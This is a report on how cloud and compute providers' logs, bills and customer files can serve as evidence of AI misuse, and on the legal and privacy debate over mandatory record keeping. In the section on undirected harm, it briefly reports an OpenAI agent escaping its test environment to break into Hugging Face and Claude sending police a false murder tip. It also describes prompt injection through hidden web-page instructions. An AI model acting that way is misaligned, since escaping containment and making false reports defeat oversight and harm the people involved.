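# Cloud and Computing Providers' Records as Evidence of AI Misuse

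## What cloud and computing companies record about their customers

Compute providers rent out the chips, storage and networks on which other organisations train and run AI systems. They keep logs, bills, customer files and correspondence, and these infrastructure records sometimes let an investigator work out how someone misused an AI system. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group used stolen customer credentials to reach OpenAI's models on Microsoft's servers and make thousands of harmful images, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. By the time teiss, a security news site, covered the lawsuit, part of the group's own infrastructure was gone, including a code repository, so an investigator could no longer count on finding the group's files.

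### From the user to the chip

Several companies usually stand between a person who types a request and the chip that processes it. The AI developer trains the model and holds its weights (the numbers that training produces), its training data and its version history. A hosting company runs the model and can log each request against an account. The compute provider supplies the machines and measures their use. A reseller may buy access from any of these companies and sell it on. The reseller then knows the end customer, while the company it bought from sees mainly the reseller's account. Many people also use a model through another firm's product, such as a bank's chat assistant, and that firm keeps its own logs of instructions, documents and actions.

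One firm often fills several of these roles. In the Microsoft case, OpenAI developed the image model and Microsoft hosted it on Azure, its own cloud. The requests came through the accounts of Microsoft customers whose keys the group had stolen. Some of the traffic passed through an Amazon Web Services (AWS) address in Virginia, and Microsoft listed the network company Cloudflare among the firms whose services the group relied on. The group acted somewhat like a reseller, supplying illicit access to end users in several countries. The evidence was therefore spread across several companies, and the account names in Microsoft's logs alone would have led to the customers whose keys were stolen.

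*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "compute provider" only for firms that sell flexible access to hardware, not for services that sell a ready-made model. The distinction matters to investigators because a company that answers requests to a model necessarily handles the text of those requests, while one that rents out bare machines typically designs its service so that it cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data.

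*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) examines how much the investigator's position matters, using a hypothetical financial advice firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and finally makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can match up its logs, prompts and the assistant's actions, but cannot look inside the model. The model's developer can, and can also test whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, has to reason from a substitute model, and reaches a much less confident conclusion. Anything more depends on the developer's cooperation, for which there is no standard procedure.

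### The kinds of record

Companies keep almost all of these records for reasons that have nothing to do with investigating AI.

| Kind of record | Why a company keeps it | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log (a time-stamped list of which account did what to which resource, and from where) | Security, fault-finding, customers' oversight of their own staff | That an account called a certain model at a certain time from a certain address |
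| Network records | Routing traffic, spotting faults and attacks | That two machines exchanged data, when, and how much |
| Content logs | Detecting abuse, debugging, checking quality | What a user asked for and what the model returned |
| Metering and bills | Charging customers, planning capacity | How much computing a customer used, of what type and for how long |
| Identity and payment files | Getting paid, preventing fraud, obeying sanctions and tax law | Which person or firm stood behind an account |
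| Support tickets | Solving customers' technical problems | What a customer was trying to build, and what the provider's staff knew about it |
| Contracts and correspondence | Settling price, service and permitted use | Who ordered the service, for what stated purpose and on what terms |

An AWS guide to CloudTrail, the company's audit-log service, works through a case that illustrates how the technical records fit together. In September 2025 an intruder exploited a flaw in a customer's web application and obtained the temporary credentials of the server behind it. The audit log shows that the intruder tried and failed to create a new user at 15:53:49, then signed in to the management website six minutes later. At 17:20 the intruder requested a list of available AI models in a different AWS region, and at 17:25:48 sent a request to one of them, Amazon's Nova Pro. The steps can be linked because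 they share the same server role and internet address. AWS then advises investigators to compare these times with network records, and to check usage and billing data for spikes that do not fit the customer's normal work.

These records reveal a lot, but they have two gaps. The identity field led to a compromised machine rather than a person. The audit log held the length of the request and of the answer, but not their text. AWS stores the text only if the customer has turned on a separate log, and without that log nobody could recover it.

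A bill can be the first sign of misuse. In another AWS case, a finance team notices an unexplained jump in computing charges from machines that an intruder set up to mine cryptocurrency. The investigators calculate the cost by multiplying the hours each machine ran by its hourly price. The same calculation would work if someone ran an AI model on hijacked machines, but the bill alone would not show whether the machines were used for AI or for mining. There is a separate technical literature on how much more usage data can reveal.

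The records also differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. Customers supply their own names, billing addresses and device details, and Heim and colleagues note that they can fake much of this. The provider itself measures which type of hardware a customer rented and how many hours it ran, in order to charge for them, and Heim and colleagues judge these records very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. An audit log contains both kinds of information. In an AWS example about deleted files, the intruder had labelled the session "dev-migration-script" to make it look like routine engineering, and the log recorded that label along with the true time and address.

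Support tickets, contracts and letters get little attention in the technical literature. Heim and colleagues sort what providers collect into customer information, billing data and technical data about clusters, single computers and workloads (computing jobs, such as training a model or answering queries with one). An email to an account manager doesn't clearly fit any of these groups. Yet people write such documents to explain themselves, and a customer who asks an engineer for help has to describe the problem. These documents may well be more useful than even a large number of log entries for establishing a customer's purpose and what the provider knew.

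### Content and metadata

Content is what a customer stores, sends or receives, including prompts and model outputs. Metadata is other information about use, such as the account, time, duration, volume and address. In the Nova Pro case, the metadata recorded 944 tokens in and 126 out (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 700 words of request and 95 of answer. Those counts could fit a harmless test or a request to summarise a stolen document included in the prompt.

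Content is therefore the stronger evidence of intention, and courts already see it. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, reports a Washington Post count of at least 12 cases in the United States over two years in which chatbot histories served as evidence. Experts said the histories gave unprecedented clarity about what the person had been thinking. The count is small, and it covers only cases in which someone had obtained the history.

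Metadata can reveal content, so the boundary between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. The storage log in the deleted-files example listed file names, and a name like "pii-database.csv" suggests that the file contains personally identifiable information (PII). Heim and colleagues also warn that some technical measurements of a customer's hardware use could expose details of the customer's data.

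### Live monitoring and reconstruction

Live monitoring means examining activity as it happens in order to stop it. Reconstruction starts from a known or suspected harm and works backwards through whatever records remain. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that its findings must hold up if challenged in court or before a regulator, so investigators have to show that nobody altered the evidence. They also point out that some of the most revealing evidence is rarely recorded. The exact text the model was processing at a given moment and its internal state as it answered are usually lost when the request ends.

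Monitoring requires a provider to watch what its customers are doing constantly, though most of them have done nothing wrong. For reconstruction, the provider needs to have kept records that it can find later. Heim and colleagues similarly distinguish record keeping, which needs no active processing, from verification, in which the provider checks who its customers are and what they run.

It can be hard to find the record that matches a particular incident. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) studied how to trace an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, such as browsing, sending messages or running code. The victim sees the agent's actions but not the account behind it. The company hosting the model has logs tied to an account, but it can't see what the agent does in the outside world or quickly pick out one session from the many running at once.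 The researchers propose planting distinctive content where the agent will read it, then having the host search its logs for that content within a narrow time window. This worked well in their tests, but it requires an agent that is still active and will read the planted content, so it offers little help with an operation that ended months ago.

For a single incident, though, Chocron and colleagues consider the ordinary methods good enough. Investigators combine platform records, infrastructure logs, payment trails and legal orders until they can identify a person. Chocron and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with large numbers of cases. An outsider's report often starts the process. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, investigated claims by the security firm Gambit and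 then banned the accounts involved. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach in recent months, which may have been true, or its logs may have missed the intrusion.

### What counts as misuse

Misuse means that a person or organisation deliberately uses an AI system, or the computing power behind it, to break the law, violate people's rights, or do something the supplier's terms forbid. Stealing access to the service also counts, whatever the thief does with it. For example, three of the users described in Microsoft's complaint gained unlawful access but do not appear to have made any images that broke the company's rules.

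Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes cases involving criminals, companies and governments. The criminals include suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The companies include sellers of commercial spyware. The government cases include state propaganda institutions and an espionage operation against Ukrainian and other European targets that Anthropic links to Russia. The report also lists surveillance and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, as harms. Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable it had found and does not present them as typical.

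The definition of misuse is hardest to apply to governments. A state can make its own conduct legal at home, which leaves only human rights or the supplier's terms to judge it by. The two sides may then agree on every fact in the records and still dispute whether any misuse took place.

Harm that nobody directed is different from misuse. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, one of several incidents Anthropic disclosed in which the system had gone wrong on government websites. Chocron and colleagues put the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the same category. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken in without anyone telling it to. The widely used definition of an AI incident from the OECD, an intergovernmental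 economic organisation, includes both misuse and undirected harm because it covers malfunction as well as use. Investigators need to separate them because misuse leads to someone who wanted the result, while undirected harm leads to whoever built, configured or failed to supervise the system.

An investigator often cannot tell at first whether a person directed the harm, and has to use the same records to find out. In a mixed case, an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an innocent customer's AI agent reads and follows them, so the log shows the customer's account even though the outsider directed the harm.

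### What a reconstruction has to establish

An investigator needs to know who acted, what they did, when, with which model, and on whose orders. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what AI companies would have to keep for this: complete inputs and outputs, with timestamps, user and session identifiers, location, and a model identifier. The model identifier is easy to neglect, but companies update their models without announcing it, so an investigator who repeats the original request months later may be testing a different system.

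The time of an action is usually the easiest thing to establish, because audit logs record it to the second. Establishing what someone did depends on whether anyone logged the content. The people responsible can be harder to identify, as the Microsoft complaint shows. After investigation and court-ordered disclosure, Microsoft named four people it accused of running the scheme, in Iran, Hong Kong, Britain and Vietnam. It had identified a fifth person, in Illinois, but did not name them because of possible criminal proceedings. It knew others only by an online alias or a probable country of residence. Stolen keys make identification harder still. Anthropic describes one intruder who used a victim's AI key for about three weeks to attack further organisations, while the account would have been in the victim's name.

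The hardest question is who ordered the AI's actions. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a study of the AI agent OpenClaw, proposes sorting each of an agent's actions into one of four groups: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent began it on its own, or the evidence does not allow an answer. This classification covers only the link between the user and the agent. Model logs are unlikely to show whether the user was acting for an employer or a ministry, so investigators also need contracts, payment files and letters.

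### The telephone comparison and three positions

Telephone companies were in a similar position long before cloud computing. They kept lists of who had called whom, when and for how long so that they could bill customers. Investigators and governments found those lists useful even though they didn't record what the callers said.

Heim and colleagues point to compulsory record keeping in telecommunications and finance, and argue that the law should also require compute providers to keep their records because they are valuable evidence. Opponents say compulsory records endanger lawful users, since a government, a thief or the provider itself can use them against people who have done nothing wrong. A more sceptical view is that the records will be missing where they matter most, because the most capable misusers can run models on their own machines or buy services that store nothing.

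## The case for using providers as record keepers

People who misuse AI have good reason to avoid keeping records of it or to destroy any they have. Heim and colleagues think legally requiring compute providers to keep records is especially important where the use may be unlawful, because the developers may not keep adequate records voluntarily.

### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues describe record keeping as one of four roles that compute providers could play in regulating AI:

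- Securing: protecting models, training data and infrastructure from theft and attack.
- Record keeping: collecting and maintaining high-level information about who uses the infrastructure and how much.
- Verifying: checking who customers are and whether their workloads match what they have declared.
- Enforcing: slowing or cutting off access for customers who break the rules.

The roles partly depend on each other. Suppose a developer says it trained several small models rather than one large model that the law would have required it to report. The provider can check this only if it has a record of the computing the developer used.

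The records would serve three purposes. Governments could use aggregated, anonymous figures to track the growth of AI and plan policy. Regulators and providers could connect accounts to real people and companies. After an incident, investigators could work out where the fault arose (forensics) and who was responsible for it (attribution). Investigating a particular misuse requires records that identify the customer, so anonymous figures would not help.

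Heim and colleagues claim that record keeping needs no active processing. This seems right for bills and usage data, but less so for identity. Customers can give false names, so linking accounts to real people also involves checking identities, which is part of the verifying role. The legal proposals described below would all require more than passive record keeping.

The proposal also separates keeping records from reporting them. In many cases the provider would hold the records itself and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. Regulators might get high-level usage figures on request, while the detailed records would stay confidential unless enforcement or a court case required them. This is much more modest than a government database of everyone's computing, although a government can still misuse the power to demand records.

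### The comparison with banks and telephone companies

Many industries already do this kind of work for governments. Some countries make communications companies keep records of their customers' activities for a fixed time; Heim and colleagues cite Australia. Banks must keep records, verify identities and act to prevent illicit money flows. Airlines keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding to some people.

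*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) looks more closely at banking, where reporting rules have a mixed history. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across days and accounts, a practice known as structuring. Compliance is also expensive, and by one estimate it cost US financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022.

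Egan and Heim expect a computing scheme to cost much less, because it would cover far fewer providers and customers. The banking history supports their view that a duty to keep records needs real penalties. It is weaker evidence that the records help solve crimes, since reporting rates and compliance costs measure how much paperwork banks produce, not how often it leads investigators to a culprit.

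### When nobody knows who ran the model

If someone misuses a model that its developer hosts, the developer can examine the account and close it. But if the developer has published the model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere, and the developer has no log of what they do with it. The same problem arises when someone steals a model's weights.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) argues that the compute provider can fill this gap. Most large-scale use of AI runs on big clusters that cloud companies own. Large models need a lot of memory, so it is useful to spread them over many chips, and renting those chips in a data centre is usually the cheapest way to get them. Somebody running an open model at scale is therefore likely to be a compute provider's customer. The provider may be able to find out who deployed the model, help establish whether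 it derives from another model or was stolen, and switch it off.

O'Brien and colleagues compare this with websites that sell illegal drugs. The people behind such sites often remain anonymous, but the authorities can still have the hosting company shut down the servers. O'Brien and colleagues want a similar direct line between law enforcement and compute providers, so that police can alert providers about a model and get a quick response.

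Using providers as record keepers only works once investigators have found the right provider. They have to start with the harm (a flood of fraudulent messages, for example), trace it to a machine, and identify the company that owns the machine before they can ask who rented it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that tracing an incident back to a provider needs more work before it is practical. They suggest that watermarks or signatures in a model's output might help, and say that the hardest cases may need more intrusive methods. Provider records are valuable for linking a machine to an account and the account to a person, but they help much less with tracing the harm to a machine, unless the attacker's machine contacted the victim directly and left an address behind.

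### Know-your-customer checks

Know-your-customer checks require a company to verify who a customer is and keep proof of it. Egan and Heim propose them for customers who use very large amounts of computing. They measure computing in operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication, and would initially set the threshold at the number used to train leading models of 2023 such as GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. A provider could calculate a customer's total from the chip-hours on its bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold and cutting off access for any who reach it without having passed the checks.

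The provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and beneficial owners (the people who control a company or own at least a quarter of it), it would collect full names and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. The provider would check these details against official registries. It would also ask what the computing was for and watch for patterns of use that didn't fit the answer. It would keep records of when it had granted or denied computing above the threshold, partly to help investigations.

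Ownership details in a provider's customer file might help investigators identify the people behind a shell company. Even a false statement of purpose would be useful, because investigators could compare it with the usage records and show that the customer had misled the provider. Records of refusals could show that a customer looked for computing elsewhere after one company turned it away.

Nearly all the misuse described so far in this report would fall below the scheme's computing threshold. Making abusive images with stolen keys, for example, takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a frontier model. Egan and Heim say that their scheme would miss some dangerous uses, since some smaller models already raise concerns about biochemical weapons and need little computing. The proposal also covers only the development of models and leaves large-scale use of finished ones to future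 work. Egan and Heim reject a threshold low enough to catch everything because it would burden industry and produce too much information to be useful. That is reasonable for overseeing frontier development, but the scheme would give investigators very little on ordinary criminals.

### Attempts to make it law

The US government proposed something much broader, though only for foreign customers. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for customers of US cloud companies. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added duties concerning AI training in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security then published a proposed rule in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

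The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, wanted to make it easier to investigate foreign attackers who rent American servers, use them, and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not track who their customers are, so a legal demand for the attacker's identity can yield nothing useful.

Under the rule, providers and their foreign resellers would have to obtain each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, including card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets. They would also have to record the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, with the date and time of each access. They would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The rule set no minimum amount of computing and included free trials. The Bureau left out national identity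 numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

The access records would probably be the most useful part for reconstructing an incident. A name and card number identify the customer when the account opened, while a dated list of IP addresses shows when somebody used the account and from where. However, the rule exempted accounts belonging entirely to US persons, which left a large gap. If an intruder stole an American company's access keys, as can easily happen, the rule would not have required any record of the account. If the victim was a foreign company, the identity records would describe the victim, and only the access records might point to the intruder.

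Under a separate part of the rule, providers would have to report to the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. FedScoop, a government technology news site, said the reports would include the customer's name, address, phone number and internet address. The order's initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations, enough to keep tens of thousands of the best chips of the time busy for about three months. Such a report could later help establish who made a model, but it would contain nothing about what anyone did with the model afterwards.

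*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the rule's goal of keeping foreign attackers off American clouds but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective. (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, means renting out basic computing resources.) When the Bureau first asked for views in 2021, some companies and groups had made the similar point that skilled attackers know how to get around identity checks.

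In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. The basic identity and record-keeping duties came from Trump's own 2021 order, so the revocation did not remove them. Even so, the rule seems to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the rule. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, which covers events up to January 2026, still describes the final rule as yet to come.

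VOVE ID also reports that by January 2026 the Bureau had made customer checks a condition of export licences for advanced AI chips. If so, some checks are now required, but only of companies that need a licence, and most customers of American clouds would not be checked.

Congress has also approached the problem through export controls. These restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023 that Chinese companies could still use the same chips remotely through a cloud service. A bill introduced that July would have banned this. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban, partly because a provider can see how much computing a remote customer uses and cut off access, whereas nobody can recall a chip once it is exported. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. Such a law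 would give providers a strong reason to find out who their customers are, even if it did not specify which records to keep.

California came closer than the federal government to requiring records on domestic customers. Senate Bill 1047 would have required operators of very large computing clusters to keep records whenever a customer bought enough computing to train one of the large models the bill covered. The operator would have had to record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose, assess whether the customer meant to train such a model, and retain the internet addresses and times of access. It would also have had to keep records of its compliance for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people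 used them. Senate Bill 53, the narrower law California adopted in 2025, has no equivalent requirement for cluster operators.

### What the argument depends on

The case for using providers as record keepers holds only if a few companies control most of the computing, already have the records, and have interests that differ from their customers'.

The first is fairly secure for frontier training. Heim and colleagues consider a developer who splits a training run between providers to stay under a reporting threshold. If the threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs ten times as much computing power, the developer would need more than ten providers with enough spare capacity, and would have to avoid notice at all of them. A criminal who needs a few chips for a weekend doesn't face these obstacles, and can rent the chips from a small company or buy them.

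Heim and colleagues concluded from interviews, public information and the privacy policies of large and small providers that record keeping is "highly feasible". However, the companies and groups that answered the Bureau in 2021 reported that providers collect no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally require an email address and a payment method. These findings are compatible, since a privacy policy lists what a company may collect, which can be much more than it holds on any particular customer. Almost all providers probably have usage and billing data, but good identity records may be less common, and a legal duty would change those records most.

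The third premise is the weakest. An independent provider has little reason to falsify its records to protect one customer among thousands. But Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their computing providers. Heim and colleagues concede that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. They suggest outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, licences for compute providers and, in some cases, direct inspections. These measures are sensible, but they lose some of the idea's original appeal, which was that the regulator could rely on a company with no stake in the matter.

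Heim and colleagues also accept that their approach suits the risks of large-scale training and deployment better than AI risks in general, and that better hardware or software could reduce the need for big data centres. They argue that other regulation should fill these gaps. But providers may be more useful for investigating past misuse than these limits suggest, because they have bills and access records for small customers too, and O'Brien and colleagues' method of attribution could work at scales far below frontier training.

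But the narrow focus also helps Heim and colleagues answer worries about privacy. They argue that their scheme mostly concerns a few large corporations, and that privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals far more strictly than companies. A duty broad enough to help with everyday misuse would also have to cover individuals and small businesses, nearly all of them law-abiding, so this argument would no longer work.

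## The case that mandatory records put lawful users at risk

The civil-liberties objection to mandatory records applies even if the requirement was designed in good faith. Once the records exist, anyone who can demand or steal them can use them for purposes other than the original one.

Google's Location History, for example, logged the position of users' phones about every two minutes so that people could look up a restaurant they had visited or get updates on their commute. More than 500 million people turned the feature on. In 2016 police sent Google the first geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone near a crime scene around the time of the crime. Google received 982 of these warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026).

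That case began with the robbery of a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Google gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the building, then data covering a longer period and a wider area for nine of them, and finally three names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The data for three of the nine phones included trips to or from homes, a school and a hospital. Justice Jackson pointed out in a concurring opinion that police had first wanted the extra data and account details for all 19 users, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted.

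AI records can be more revealing than a map of someone's movements. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports on a discussion held by the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, academics and civil-society organisations. People sometimes tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, and the chatbot's provider may also store what it has inferred about them. An AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords.

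Thieves also want these records. In July 2024 AT&T disclosed that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers from an account with a cloud company. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, but not what anyone had said. The Commerce Department's proposed rule for foreign cloud customers would have created a similar target, and small resellers, which may be worse at protecting data than Amazon or Microsoft, would have held some of the files.

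The objection is weaker for records that providers already keep. A company needs billing records to know what its customers owe, so a law requiring it to keep them would add little risk. The danger comes from requiring providers to collect new details, keep old ones longer, or link records they would otherwise store separately.

### How US investigators obtain the records

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect data that people leave with communications and computing companies. The Act's main rules on government access are in the U.S. Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, which specifies the legal process the government needs to obtain each kind of record.

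| Legal tool | What investigators need | What they can get | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually only relevance to an investigation, with no judge's approval beforehand | Name, address, session times, type and length of service, network addresses, card or bank account number | Who paid for an account and where they connected from |
| Court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, but not content | Detailed logs of the machines or models the account used |
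| Warrant | A judge's finding of probable cause | Content, and all of the above | Prompts, outputs and training data |

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022) classifies cloud companies as remote computing services. Under the Act, investigators can get content from these companies with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer first, though investigators can sometimes delay the notice. A federal appeals court has gone further and required a warrant for the content of emails.

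Congress wrote the Act in the 1980s with rented storage and data processing in mind, and it isn't clear how it applies to chatbots. Its rule for remote computing covers content only if a company holds it solely to provide storage or processing and isn't allowed to access it for other purposes. A company that trains its models on users' conversations might not meet the second condition.

The government doesn't have to notify a customer when it obtains records other than content. A U.S. Code provision on gag orders also lets it ask a court to forbid the provider from telling the customer. Investigators can tell a provider to preserve whatever it has for 90 days while they seek a subpoena, court order or warrant, and can renew the request for another 90 days. The Congressional Research Service notes that one appeals court found such a request was not an unreasonable seizure under the Constitution.

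An investigator can therefore get much of the information needed to identify an account holder without seeking a judge's approval, and so can an official who wants to identify a critic.

### From dialled numbers to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Since the 1960s, courts have usually decided whether something is a search by asking whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police generally need a warrant for a search, but the amendment doesn't restrict them if there was no search.

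In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court decided that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to telephones. A phone company had recorded the numbers a suspect dialled from home after police asked it to without a warrant. The Court reasoned that by dialling the numbers, he had given them to the company and accepted the risk that it would pass them on. Under this principle, known as the third-party doctrine, people generally lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company.

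*Miller* is especially relevant to mandatory records because the bank had kept its copies under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that Egan and Heim use as a model for computing. The Court rejected the customer's argument that the government was getting around the Constitution by first requiring the records and then demanding them.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the doctrine. Investigators had obtained at least a week of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that this was a search because a history of someone's movements reveals far more than a list of dialled numbers, and because people don't really choose to share it. A phone produces that history automatically, and modern life is hard without a phone.

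On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the government's arguments in *Chatrie* that two hours of location data was too little to count and that users had chosen to turn Location History on. Even a short period of data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a defence lawyer. As for choice, Google had repeatedly urged people to turn the feature on and warned Android users that their devices wouldn't work correctly without it. Justice Kagan also wrote, more broadly, that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

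The decision was 6–3, but only five justices joined that opinion. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result because he saw the location data as Chatrie's own papers, and he asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". The Court did not decide whether this warrant was valid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, predicts that the evidence against Chatrie will still be admissible because police relied on the warrant in good faith.

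*Chatrie* probably protects AI conversations much better than billing records. The Court compared Location History to emails, photos and calendars, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat history fits that description. A company's invoice for 500 hours of chip time is much closer to the bank records in *Miller*. Detailed logs of a person's chatbot use fall in between, since the times and IP addresses alone can show when someone was awake and where they were.

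Lower courts were divided before *Chatrie*. William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court found that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. If a search query gets no protection, a prompt may not either. According to NC Criminal Law, *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on that approach for digital information. The U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled on searches or prompts.

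### Lu's line between usage and content

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), published before *Chatrie*, examines what the US government could make compute providers report about their customers. Lu thinks it is mostly safe for the government to require objective information, such as how much computing a customer bought, when a training run took place, and the customer's name, address and payment details. Providers already use this information to run their businesses, as the phone company did in *Smith*.

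Lu thinks customers have a much stronger claim to privacy in encrypted content. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers keep their own encryption keys, and offer confidential computing, which hides data from the provider even during processing. Using these tools is something like locking a briefcase. She argues that this should count for more than the behaviour in *Carpenter*, where the phone created the records without its owner doing anything.

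The legal scholar Orin Kerr disputed the briefcase comparison in 2001. He argued that encryption is more like writing in a code or a foreign language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped police from working out what a text means. Lu replies that nobody can learn or guess a modern encryption key as they might a language, so encryption keeps people out as a lock does. Lu seems right about the technology, but the Supreme Court hasn't settled the legal question.

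#### Providers as government agents

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a company can search its own servers without a warrant unless it is acting on the government's behalf. In one case, Facebook avoided being treated as a government agent by saying it had its own business reasons to look for child abuse images. In another, a court noted that the law required Google to report such images when it found them but not to search for them. Lu concludes that the Commerce Department's draft reporting rule would not have turned providers into government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. A law that made providers inspect their customers' training data would be much more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

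This argument is weak against simple record keeping. A provider that stores its bills for an extra year isn't searching anything, and *Miller* suggests that a legal duty to keep a record doesn't by itself give the customer a right to privacy in it. Lu acknowledges that providers could defend even active monitoring by pointing to their own rules against illegal use.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that a company's software flagged but no employee viewed. Two have required a warrant and two have not. If a provider's software flags an account for suspicious AI use and no employee checks it, investigators could therefore need a warrant in some parts of the country but not in others.

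#### Terms of service

Providers might instead claim that customers agreed to a search when they accepted the terms of service. Some courts have accepted this argument for files on Microsoft's OneDrive and Dropbox. Others have rejected it, comparing the customer to a tenant who keeps a right to privacy even though the landlord can enter. Lu notes that the three big cloud companies state in their terms that customers control their own data, and that none says it will monitor content for the police. She concludes that these terms may not be enough to remove a customer's protection.

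The weakness in Lu's reading is that a company can rewrite its terms. Amazon already reserves the right to investigate suspected violations of its rules. The reading also fits rented machines better than hosted models, because a chatbot company that tells users it checks conversations for abuse gives them more warning than a cloud company that promises not to look.

#### Compelled speech

Lu's last argument comes from the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. Requiring providers to report the amount of computing in a training run would pass this test, but requiring their opinion on whether a customer's model could help with cyberattacks might not, because they would have to make a judgement they may be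 unable to support.

She also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would be compelled speech. Courts have treated some computer code as expression, and a provider's encryption reflects its public promises about privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software for getting into an attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so the court never fully resolved the question.

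This is the most speculative part of her case. The main decisions she relies on concerned academics who wanted to publish encryption code, and the court withdrew one of those decisions. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function, and a tool that decrypts a customer's files looks much more like the second. The narrower objection, that a backdoor affecting every customer is a disproportionate way to find a few dangerous ones, doesn't depend on treating code as speech and seems stronger.

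Lu thinks the government may require almost everything the record-keeping proposals cover: identities, payment details, internet addresses and amounts of computing. Officials need those details to unmask a user. Her analysis therefore protects lawful users' training data from the government well, but protects their identities much less.

### Why Europe's top court rejected blanket retention

US law mainly asks how the government gets hold of a record. European law also asks whether it may require the record to exist.

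The EU's Data Retention Directive of 2006 made telephone and internet companies keep data on all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The data covered who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where, but not the content. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union struck the Directive down.

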